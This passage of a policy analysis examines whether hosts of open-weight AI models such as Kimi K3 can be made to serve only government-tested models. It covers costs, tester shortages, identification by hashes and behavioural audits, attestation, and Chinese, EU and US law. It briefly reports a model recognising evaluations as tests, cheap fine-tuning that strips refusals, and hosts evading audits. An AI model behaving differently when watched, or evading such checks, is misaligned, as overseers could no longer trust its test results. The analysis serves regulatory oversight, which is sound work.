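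A moderately capable host that wants to cheat can defeat most of the controls it is supposed to operate, reducing the number that work from nine to two. None work against a foreign government, but that matters less here because a duty on commercial hosts is not meant to bind governments. To catch a cheating host, regulators would need to gather evidence from outside it, for example by posing as customers or comparing its records with those of routers.

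The ratings have had only a weak check. A second person re-rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.74 with credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With so few mechanisms, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. In both disagreements, the second rater thought a mechanism with the top rating was not yet ready, which would reduce the count from fifteen to thirteen. Nobody re-rated the scores against opponents, so the exact numbers in the table are one person's judgement. The zero for state-level operators is more secure because it follows from their control of the machines.

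### Who pays for a shared result

If one host pays for a test and the result is public, its competitors can use the result for free, so each host has a reason to wait for another to go first. Keeping results private removes that incentive, but then seven hosts would each pay to test the same weights.

A fixed cost also favours large companies. Computing is a small part of it. Renting a server with eight B300s for 30 days costs about $39,000 at Spheron's November price, and specialist staff would probably cost much more. Suppose a full test costs $1 million, an invented figure. One such server running all year produces about 55 billion tokens at the speed Openzeka measured with 64 users.

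| How hosts pay for the test | One-server host, per million tokens | Hundred-server host, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Each host pays for its own test | $18.00 | $0.18 |
| Seven hosts split one test equally | $2.60 | $0.03 |
| Hosts pay in proportion to use | $0.17 | $0.17 |

The last row assumes one host with a hundred servers and six with one each. Since K3's output sells for about $15 per million tokens, paying for a separate test would ruin a small host, while a fee based on use would barely affect hosts of either size. Hosts that join later would pay the same rate, so nobody would gain by waiting. Moonshot's revenue share already requires hosts to count tokens, though checking their counts has proved difficult.

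This fee can't recover the cost of testing a model that fails, because that model earns no revenue. A small charge on the hosted use of all large open models would cover those tests too. Taxpayers could also pay, on the grounds that the public benefits from the information.

Exempting small hosts from the whole duty would be simpler, but attackers could then use an exempt host. Lawmakers could instead waive only the fee for small hosts and still require them to follow the list, which is cheap to do if a host can tell which models it is serving.

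Small companies also have an interest as customers. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups warned in July that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. A 30-day wait is much milder than a ban, but an allow-list with too few testers would in effect ban every model still waiting to be tested.

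### Delay and the shortage of testers

Sexton points out that new frontier models appear every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. Even a 30-day test can take up much of a model's time as a developer's latest release. K3 was Moonshot's newest open model only until November, and such a test would have used up roughly a quarter to a third of that period.

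CAISI has shown that it can test a single model quickly. It says it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it. Testing every model would require more capacity. If 50 new models a year each need 30 days, about four tests will be under way at any time (50 × 30 ÷ 365). If every modified version also counts as a new model, the 37 quantised versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face would alone keep about three more tests going all year. A practical rule would let a version share the original's result unless someone had trained it further or had reason to think it was more dangerous.

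Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, calls that too little for systematic testing, and asks for at least $100 million. Just Security estimates that $60 million would cover regular evaluations of Chinese models alongside CAISI's other work. It also suggests standing joint assessments with allied governments, which would divide the work and make the results harder for China to dismiss as protectionism.

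A legal deadline would protect hosts from a slow agency, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. If hosts could then serve the model without restrictions, an underfunded agency would let dangerous models through. If hosts had to keep waiting, the deadline would have no effect. One compromise is to let hosts serve the model to verified customers after 30 days, with filters and full records, until the agency reports its result. Sexton similarly wants staged releases that start with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

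### What a pass should mean

A pass can mislead customers who take it as a guarantee. Sexton describes a finding that a model is safe as "an assessment, not a scientific fact". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a standard coding test would contain no prompts that touch on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Just Security cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when given such prompts.

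The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anzen Research's audit of K3 found that the model almost always recognised the tests as tests. Some measures of bad behaviour changed several-fold between two configurations, and some refusals came from the provider's filters instead of the model. A result from one host may therefore not hold at another. It would make sense for one tester to measure the weights' capabilities on behalf of all hosts, and for inspectors to check each host's filters separately.

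Results also go out of date when a new version appears. In July, K3 was well behind the best closed models in cyber tests. By December, its successor, K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A host that upgraded its customers to K3.1 Pro based on K3's result would have been relying on a test of a much weaker model.

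Hosts will want legal protection in return for following the rules. A safe harbour would shield a host from liability for a customer's attack if the model had passed its tests, the filters worked and the records were in order. Without one, a cautious host might refuse to offer any powerful open model, whatever its test results. But if the protection is too broad, hosts will stop looking for problems once they have a certificate.

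A narrower safe harbour would cover only the exact model version that passed and would expire after a fixed period. It would end earlier if the host learned of a serious flaw or the agency withdrew the pass. Just Security's proposal for conditional market access includes withdrawal when later testing reveals a flaw the original test missed. The agency would then have to notify every host that had relied on the result, and each host would have to find the affected version on its servers.

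## Whether a host can tell which model it is serving

The fourth premise, that hosts can tell which models they are serving, is needed because a host cannot withhold or withdraw a model unless it knows where that model is running. How much a host can see depends mostly on who loaded the model. A regulator also needs a way to check what the host reports.

### What the operator can see

With a managed endpoint, the host loads the model files itself, so it knows the publisher, the version and the number of bits per weight. It can therefore tell which model it is serving, as long as it is competent and honest.

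With a dedicated endpoint, the host stores the customer's files, and its software has to read them to run the model. A short configuration file among them names the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and other parts that the weights fit into. The host can therefore inspect the model, although it may have promised the customer not to.

Amazon already runs a limited automatic check on models that customers upload to its Bedrock service. The import software reads each model's configuration file and rejects any architecture not on a fixed list. In August, *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) checked five leading open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, against the import rules, and none qualified. K3 is also far above the 200 GB size limit. Amazon probably based the list on what its software can run, since it also excludes a harmless 19 GB model from Alibaba. But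 the list shows that a host can refuse uploads by architecture without anyone looking at them.

Such a gate is hard to fool with a false label. If a customer relabels Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 as an older, permitted Qwen model, loading fails because the older design has no place for many of the newer model's weights. However, the gate checks a model's design, not who developed it. Moonshot's Kimi-Dev-72B gets through because Moonshot built it on an older Qwen model. A customer can also train a permitted model to imitate a forbidden one and upload the result. Customers rejected by the import service can use two other Amazon products, SageMaker and EC2, which run all five of the leading models.

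EC2 rents out GPUs, and the operator sees little beyond how heavily the hardware is used. The usage data that Heim and colleagues would use to tell training from inference does not identify the model. Even memory use would leave doubt, because the files of K3 and K3.1 Pro are the same size. If K3 had passed a test, the operator could not tell whether a customer was running it or the untested K3.1 Pro.

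### Matching the files

The simplest way to identify a file is by its hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. In practice, two files have the same hash only if they are identical. A regulator could publish the hashes of the files it tested, and a host could check its own copies against them in minutes or hours.

Any change to a model's weight file produces a new hash, even if the model behaves almost as before. Suppose a tiny model chooses between two tokens, "yes" and "no". For each token, it multiplies four weights by the inputs 2, 1, 3 and 1 and adds the results. Someone quantises the model by rounding every weight to one decimal place.

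| Token | Original weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.62, −0.31, 0.18, 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 2.0 |
| no | 0.24, 0.33, −0.12, 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.2, 0.3, −0.1, 0.5 | 0.9 |

The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives "yes" a probability of

e^1.96 ÷ (e^1.96 + e^0.96) ≈ 73%

in the original and 75% in the rounded copy. All eight weights have changed, so the two hashes have nothing in common. Changing one weight out of K3's 2.8 trillion would have the same effect on the hash and no noticeable effect on the answers.

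This weakness matters much more for a deny-list than for an allow-list. A customer can get a banned model past a deny-list of hashes by changing one of its weights. Under an allow-list, the same change turns an approved file into an unapproved one, so the customer gains nothing. However, harmless copies, such as a version that a host quantised to save memory, would need separate approval.

A host can link a copy to its original by comparing their weights. One common measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists of numbers are in exact proportion and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the original and rounded "yes" weights it is 0.999. Light further training also changes most weights only slightly, so a host could scan an upload for resemblance to known models. The scan would miss a model trained from a different base to imitate the original, because only the behaviour would be similar.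 A determined customer could also rearrange the weights to hide the resemblance.

Architecture is quicker to compare but less specific. Moonshot reused the design of DeepSeek's V3 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so both models are labeled with the same architecture. A rule that blocked one by architecture would also block the other.

### Checking a host from outside

A regulator with legal powers can demand files and records. Customers, routers and researchers usually see only the replies, so they have developed tests that compare a host's replies with those of a trusted copy. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the comparison works by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. The distance between host and reference is

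agreement within the reference + agreement within the host − 2 × agreement between them

where each term is an average over pairs of replies. If all three averages are 12, the distance is 0. If replies from different sources agree at only 9 positions, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. The researchers then work out how large a distance chance alone would produce.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, a token-comparing version of this test typically detected quantisation or hidden watermarks 77% of the time. In summer 2024 the researchers applied the character version to 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as a completely different model would. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and Together AI's passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together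 AI.

These results are now out of date, and they do not show that eleven hosts cheated. A host can also change a model's output by adding its own instructions before the user's message, called a system prompt, or by using different software. *DiFR* (2025) found that several hosts of a small Llama model diverged from the reference, but noted that harmless differences in prompt formatting could be the cause. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often such differences lead to false accusations. When they added system prompts to unchanged models, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected 67% of them and a newer test 53%. Their own method, which compares which of several equivalent tools a model picks, such as calendar programs, had an error rate of 7%.

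Even a 7% false positive rate is too high for automatic penalties. Suppose 5 hosts out of 100 substitute another model and the other 95 are honest but add prompts. A test that flags all five would also flag about seven honest hosts. A positive result is therefore a good reason for an inspector to ask for the files, but a weak basis for a fine.

Tests also often miss real differences between models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell original models from quantised copies, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. A 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. Gao and colleagues' test also did no better than chance when 20% of the sampled replies came from a quantised copy.

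*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch hosts that substitute another model only some of the time. It measures how unlikely each reply would be from the claimed model, corrects for settings that affect all the replies, and counts those that are still unusually unlikely. In tests of 200 requests where another model wrote 10% of the replies, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. In one set-up, where the substitute was an older Qwen model of the same size, it never detected the substitution. The auditor also has to run the claimed model, which takes a single GPU for the models in this study but a whole server for K3.

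The most recent broad audit found few substitutions. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models by their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also has unusual ones that it tends to repeat. Forty answers identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter for $7.20, and 92 matched the model they advertised.

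One of the other four was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates as a match for its answers, two of three replies identified the model as Gemma, and the billed token counts matched Gemma's exactly. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and the endpoint had disappeared from its listings by 20 October. On the day of the audit, four of ten ordinary requests for Maverick had gone to that endpoint. A router that identifies models only by their catalogue names can send customers to the wrong model without detecting the error.

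A second endpoint, for Kimi K2.5, was probably running the right model with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh could not resolve the other two. Unofficial resellers of closed models seem to be much worse. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed an identity check, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from OpenAI's.

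These audits look for hosts that save money by serving a cheaper model. A host evading a testing rule would more likely serve a forbidden model under an approved name to customers who knew about it. The same methods could expose this, but only if the auditor's requests reached the forbidden model. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that a host that recognises an audit can send the auditor's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to another. Inspectors would need to use ordinary accounts and change their questions often, and would still miss a model offered privately to selected customers.

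### Why a test of the weights is not a test of the service

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent define what is being tested as a "served model instance", which includes the weights, the version, the number of bits per weight and the serving software. Moonshot's experience shows how much the components other than the weights matter. After complaints about Kimi K2, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the results with those from its own service. The requests tested tool calls, which are structured messages a model produces to make another program do something, such as search a database.

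Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives the results for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. These are some of them:

| Service | Tool calls made | Share in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.8% |
| Together AI | 1,893 | 84.6% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.0% |

Moonshot also scored how closely each host's copy matched its own in deciding when to call a tool. Because the model's choices are partly random, Moonshot's own service scored only about 76% against itself, so Moonshot set the passing mark at 73%. Nine of eleven outside hosts passed. Moonshot competes with these hosts and chose the measure, but it published its method and half of the test requests so others can check the results.

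The fault can lie entirely in the software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 with vLLM, which produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with almost 1,300 from Moonshot's service. One cause was that vLLM left out a marker that prompts the model to begin its reply. After the engineer and Moonshot corrected this and two other formatting problems, the number rose to about 1,000 without further training.

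An evaluator testing the faulty set-up for hacking ability would have found that the model could hardly use its tools, and might have passed it. A host with better software would then have served a much more capable model under the same certificate. A safety test therefore needs to use the best available set-up, and its result should record the software and settings as well as the hash.

The tests that Moonshot AI released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 go further. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, covering settings, images, long answers, tool calls and programming tasks, and reports that differences between hosts were "widespread". The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, and Moonshot gives hosts early access so that they can run it before launch. A regulator could require similar tests to confirm that a host's service matches the version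 that passed. These would cost much less than repeating the danger tests at every host, but they would not check the host's filters.

### When a result carries over to a derivative

A host that follows the rules still has to decide how to treat a model that someone has modified. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model for "a few thousand dollars in compute". At Spheron's November price, $3,000 rents a server with eight B300s for about 56 hours. This costs far less than training the model, and once one person has done it, others can download the modified version for free.

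Lawmakers could apply a parent model's test result to all its derivatives, require a new test when the weights have changed by more than a set amount, or require the parent to be tested with its safeguards removed and apply that result to its derivatives. The table shows how each rule would apply to four copies of a model that had passed.

| Copy | Inherit the result | Retest after a large change | Test the parent without safeguards |
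|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised by a host | Allowed | Retested, because nearly every weight changes | Allowed |
| Trained on an insurer's contracts | Allowed | Depends on the amount of training | Allowed |
| Trained to stop refusing | Allowed, though the test may have relied on refusals | Probably allowed, because the change is small | Allowed, because the test covered this case |
| Trained on specialist virology data | Allowed | Depends on the amount of training | Allowed, though the test did not cover the new knowledge |

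Letting a modified model inherit the original's test result costs little, but it gives attackers an easy way around the test. Requiring a new test only when the change exceeds a certain size is little better, because that rule catches harmless compression and can miss the removal of safeguards.

A threshold could instead measure behaviour. *Token Arena* (2026) scores how closely an endpoint's output probabilities match those of the developer's own service on 1,024 fixed prompts. It calls a score of 99.5 or more faithful, 95 to 99.5 drifted, and anything lower quantised or modified. A regulator could let the parent model's test result cover only faithful copies. But a model trained to answer questions about weapons might respond normally to nearly all of those prompts, so they would have to include dangerous requests. Such training might still be detectable indirectly. Gao and colleagues briefly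 trained a small Llama model on computer code, and their test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles.

Testing the parent model without its safeguards works best against the cheapest and most predictable attack, which is removing them. Some models that are safe enough on a managed endpoint would fail this test, so the stricter result should apply only where customers supply the weights. Retesting makes sense when further training adds knowledge in a field that the test covers. A host that trains the model for a customer can see the training data. If the customer trained it elsewhere, the host has to rely on the customer's declaration, which would be hard to disprove if it were false.

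Renamed derivatives are even harder to identify, because the host may not know they derive from another model, but their behaviour can give a clue. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer sells as its own model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match in how they answer. This resemblance does not prove that one descends from the other. Wang and colleagues found that models in the Hermes family, which one developer made by retraining several different base models, still chose tools more like their bases than like one another. Such a match could give a host reason to compare the weights, which an outside auditor cannot do.

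### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation would let a host prove what it is running to a regulator or customer who does not trust it. Some processors can run programs in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the software it loads there, that software hashes the model's weights, and the processor signs the hashes with a key built in by its manufacturer. The regulator or customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with a published list. This requires them to trust the manufacturer instead of the host.

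NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which include the H100 and the B200, support this. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one H100. With one request at a time, output fell by about 15%, from 117 tokens per second to 99. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell by less than 3%, from 971 to 943. A large model such as K3 could slow down more, because it needs at least eight GPUs that constantly exchange data, and the test used only one.

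Purely mathematical proofs that a computation used particular weights need no special hardware, but they are far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, and K3 has about 40,000 times as many.

Hosts have been slow to adopt attestation, even though many of them own suitable chips. Cai and colleagues called this slow adoption the main barrier in 2025, and in August 2026 Wu and colleagues still described the model names on hosted services as claims without cryptographic proof. To offer attestation, a host has to rebuild its service around software that outsiders can inspect, and few customers ask for attestation. A legal duty could speed adoption, though it would suit large hosts better than small ones. Attestation also has the same limits as hashes. It can prove that a host loaded a particular file,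 but not that anyone has tested that file.

### Customers' confidentiality

A company that trains an open model on its own records may regard the resulting weights as a trade secret, and the model may be able to repeat parts of those records. The company's lawyers would object to a host examining the model, and more strongly to the host passing it to a government laboratory. Ansari warns that monitoring users' requests also intrudes on their privacy.

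Heim and colleagues reply that non-confidential usage data, most of which providers already have, may be enough. Such data works for rules on training, but a testing rule depends on which model the customer runs.

The intrusion can still be small on a dedicated endpoint. The host's software already has to read every weight, so it could also compute a hash and a similarity score and report only whether the model matches one on the list. No employee would need to see the weights or any prompts. The objection is stronger when a private model matches nothing on the list and the law then requires a test of it, but the tester could send its questions to the customer's endpoint without moving the weights.

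A GPU rental firm cannot identify the model a customer is running without the customer's help, unless it searches machines it has promised not to enter. If the customer uses the protected area of the chip, even a search would not let the firm see inside. Attestation could in principle let the customer prove that it was running an approved model without revealing anything else. But the law would have to require that proof from everyone who rents enough GPUs to run a frontier-scale model, and many of them are training their own models or doing scientific calculations, so they have no approved model to show.

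## Laws that already place duties on hosts and compute providers

China requires companies to complete a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public, even if someone else trained the model. The European Union requires tests for dangerous capabilities, but places that duty on the developer rather than the host. American federal law has begun to regulate companies that supply computing power, but their new duties depend on who the customer is, not which model runs. A rule that made hosts withhold untested models would need to combine elements of all three approaches.

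### China: assessment before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that use generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, providers include companies that offer these services through a programming interface, which is how hosts sell access to models. A Chinese host that offers Kimi K3 to the public is therefore a provider, just as Moonshot is. A host that sells only to businesses can argue that it does not serve the public. Article 2 exempts companies that do not offer generative AI services to the public, such as a bank that runs a model only for its own staff.

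Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. The company tests its service, or pays an assessor to do so, and sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The provincial office tests the service itself and forwards the file to the national office, which publishes the names of the services that pass. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) treats China as already having the means to hold back a dangerous model.

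However, the test measures how a service answers rather than what its model can do, so a model could pass and still be able to take over a corporate network. TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, sets the pass marks. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities started building a further benchmark in July 2026, with data leaks and false answers among the concerns.

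TC260-003 also contained a clause very close to an allow-list rule. A company that built its service on another company's foundation model had to use a model that had completed the filing. Since November 2025, assessments have used a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as their reference, and the "T" means it is recommended, not mandatory. The 2024 clause shows that a regulator can write such a rule, but does not prove that one binds Chinese hosts today.

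A company whose application directly calls a filed model can register with its local CAC office, which is simpler than the full filing it would have to complete itself if it chose an unfiled model. The CAC also tells applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a customer in China can look up information that the American insurance clerk cannot find.

By the end of 2024, companies had filed 302 services, 238 of them that year, and had registered another 105 applications through the simpler route. So a state can process far more than the 50 models a year assumed in the earlier estimate of testing capacity. But the companies do most of the work, and running a question bank takes far fewer resources than simulating an attack on a network.

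Compliance is uneven. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI whose targets included unfiled public services, and by June it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products. That is roughly ten times the 346 services filed by the end of March, but the total includes products that broke other rules, such as tools for making fake nude images. Article 20 also lets the CAC have services offered from abroad blocked at the network, a power American regulators do not have.

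A provider that has passed the assessment may still be liable if its service later causes harm. An opinion of the Supreme People's Court, described by Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, makes providers of software-based generative AI liable only if they were at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as systems become more autonomous. A Chinese host therefore has some reason to check more than whether a model is on the filing list, because a court could find it careless for serving a model it knew to be dangerous.

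### European Union: duties on the model's provider

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built on a model. The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository, the provider is the developer rather than the repository's owner. By the same reasoning, Moonshot is the provider of K3 in Europe, and a host in Frankfurt that loads the unmodified files is not, because it neither developed the model nor was the first to supply it.

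The Act requires importers and distributors to check that certain products comply before passing them on, but Article 3 defines both roles in terms of AI systems, not models. If the Frankfurt host adds a chat page under its own brand, it becomes the provider of a system and has to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, but it still does not have to test K3 for dangerous capabilities. Even *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), which examines how rules could reach companies further down the chain, sets aside those that use a model without modifying it.

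If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market for its model, and another company builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The company then takes on all of a provider's duties, even if it trained nothing. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a testing duty on a host, but a host that sells only API access could dispute that it has built the model into a system.

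Modifying a model can also make a company its provider, but only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing operations that went into the original. If the company cannot find out that number, the guidelines set the threshold for the most capable models at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays an estimate from the House investigation that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. At Spheron's November price, that sum rents a server with eight B300s for about 82 hours. At the server's theoretical peak of around 18 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, this comes to

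18 × 10^15 × 82 × 3,600 ≈ 5.3 × 10^21 operations

which is less than 0.2% of the threshold. Williams and colleagues cite research that points the same way for capabilities. Most of the cheap improvements it studied raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have done, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, has said it expects very few modifiers to be covered. A threshold based on compute spares thousands of harmless companies, but it also lets through the change that a safety regulator would most want to catch.

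### What the open-source exemption leaves in place

Developers of open models get some relief in Europe. Cooley notes that the Act excuses them from certain technical documentation and from informing companies that build on the model, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The relief disappears for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, and Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, K3 would cross that line after

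10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Moonshot reported training the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably over the threshold. K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway because, under the guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it requires some commercial users to obtain a separate licence, as Moonshot's does.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider does this itself and does not need the Commission's approval before release. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

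Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American agency has such strong powers over a model, but Article 93 directs the request to withdraw at the provider. If Moonshot complied, it would close its European service and take down its files, but the Frankfurt host could keep selling access to its own copy. To stop the host, the Commission would need the power to serve the same order on everyone who offers the model commercially. Adding that power would take a short amendment, since the law already contains the test, the threshold and the penalties.

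The amendments to the EU AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, would mainly postpone duties for high-risk systems and give the AI Office more authority over systems that developers build on their own models. They would not add a duty for hosts or change the definition of a model's provider.

### United States: the remote-access rule

American export controls have long stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but not from renting them in other countries. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had held that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The department took the same view of letting foreigners use software on an American server, provided they could not download it.

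The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that position. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Suppliers and data centres therefore have to investigate who owns their customers.

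"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. A chip's figure is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre could give Chinese customers 23 clusters of 32 H100s, the size Hyperstack used to run K3, and stay below the limit. The count covers chips used for inference as well as training, but anyone running a single copy of a model would fall far below the limit. Companies cannot get around it by splitting a customer's work between buildings that operate as one, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

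Nothing in this test refers to the model. The table applies it to four cases in a country outside the embargoed group.

| Customer | Use | Does the new licence requirement apply? |
|---|---|---|
| American insurer | Kimi K3, through a local host | No, because the customer is American |
| Moonshot | 1,000 rented H100s serving Kimi K3 | Yes |
| Chinese carmaker | 1,000 rented H100s running an American model | Yes |
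| Chinese start-up | 32 rented H100s running any model | No, if the centre's total for such customers stays below the threshold |

A host may therefore serve a Chinese model to anyone else. If the host's chips are in Virginia, this rule doesn't stop it from serving Chinese customers either, because the licence covers movements of chips to and within foreign countries. The rule also covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, and a foreign host that pays Moonshot a share of its K3 revenue is arguably running its machines partly for Moonshot's benefit. The more natural reading is that the host runs them for the customers who send the prompts, but a cautious lawyer might want written confirmation.

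The rule could also shift more of K3's use to hosts. Moonshot already lacks computing power, and if it cannot rent chips abroad, it has more reason to let foreign companies serve the model and pay it a share.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau decides applications case by case and exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It is taking comments until 19 January, so the threshold may change. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier arrangements contestable.

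Companies reacted before any deadline passed. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers were refusing to supply chips to rental firms that rented any capacity to Chinese companies. The rule does not go that far, and Nvidia itself had capped such rentals at half of a customer's GPUs. Thousands of B300s came up for resale, and rental prices for them fell by about 7% in a month. A duty on a few suppliers can therefore change behaviour well beyond its terms, which supports the case for regulating through hosts. But cheaper B300s also make it cheaper for everyone else to run K3 without a host.

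The same rule removed the only American export control on model weights. That control came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The control covered only certain closed-weight models, so it would not have applied to K3.

### Identifying customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Firms would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The identification requirement was based on a January 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement was based on an order President Biden signed in October 2023. In January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, President Trump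 revoked the 2023 order, removing the basis for the reporting requirement. The 2021 order could still support an identification requirement, but it would bind firms only if the department issued a final rule.

The proposal would have fitted hosts badly. It covered services on which the customer can run software that is "not predefined", which describes GPU rental well. A customer of a managed endpoint runs a model that the host has chosen, so the host could have argued that the proposal didn't cover its service. Coverage of dedicated endpoints would probably have depended on how much the customer can install. The proposal also excluded American customers, and a criminal using a stolen American identity would have appeared to be one.

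California's legislature passed a broader version in 2024, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who used enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to promptly shut down whatever that customer was using "to train or operate" models. These duties again depended on the scale of a training run, so they would not have applied to someone who rented one server to run K3.

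### Knowing which models are running

The House investigation of November 2026 looked at the problem from the buyer's side. In the contents list of the House Homeland Security Committee's report, one group of recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The chairmen want a standard for recording where a model came from. They also want an "AI bill of materials", which IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes as a way for buyers to identify the models behind a product. Software companies already produce similar lists of their programs' components.

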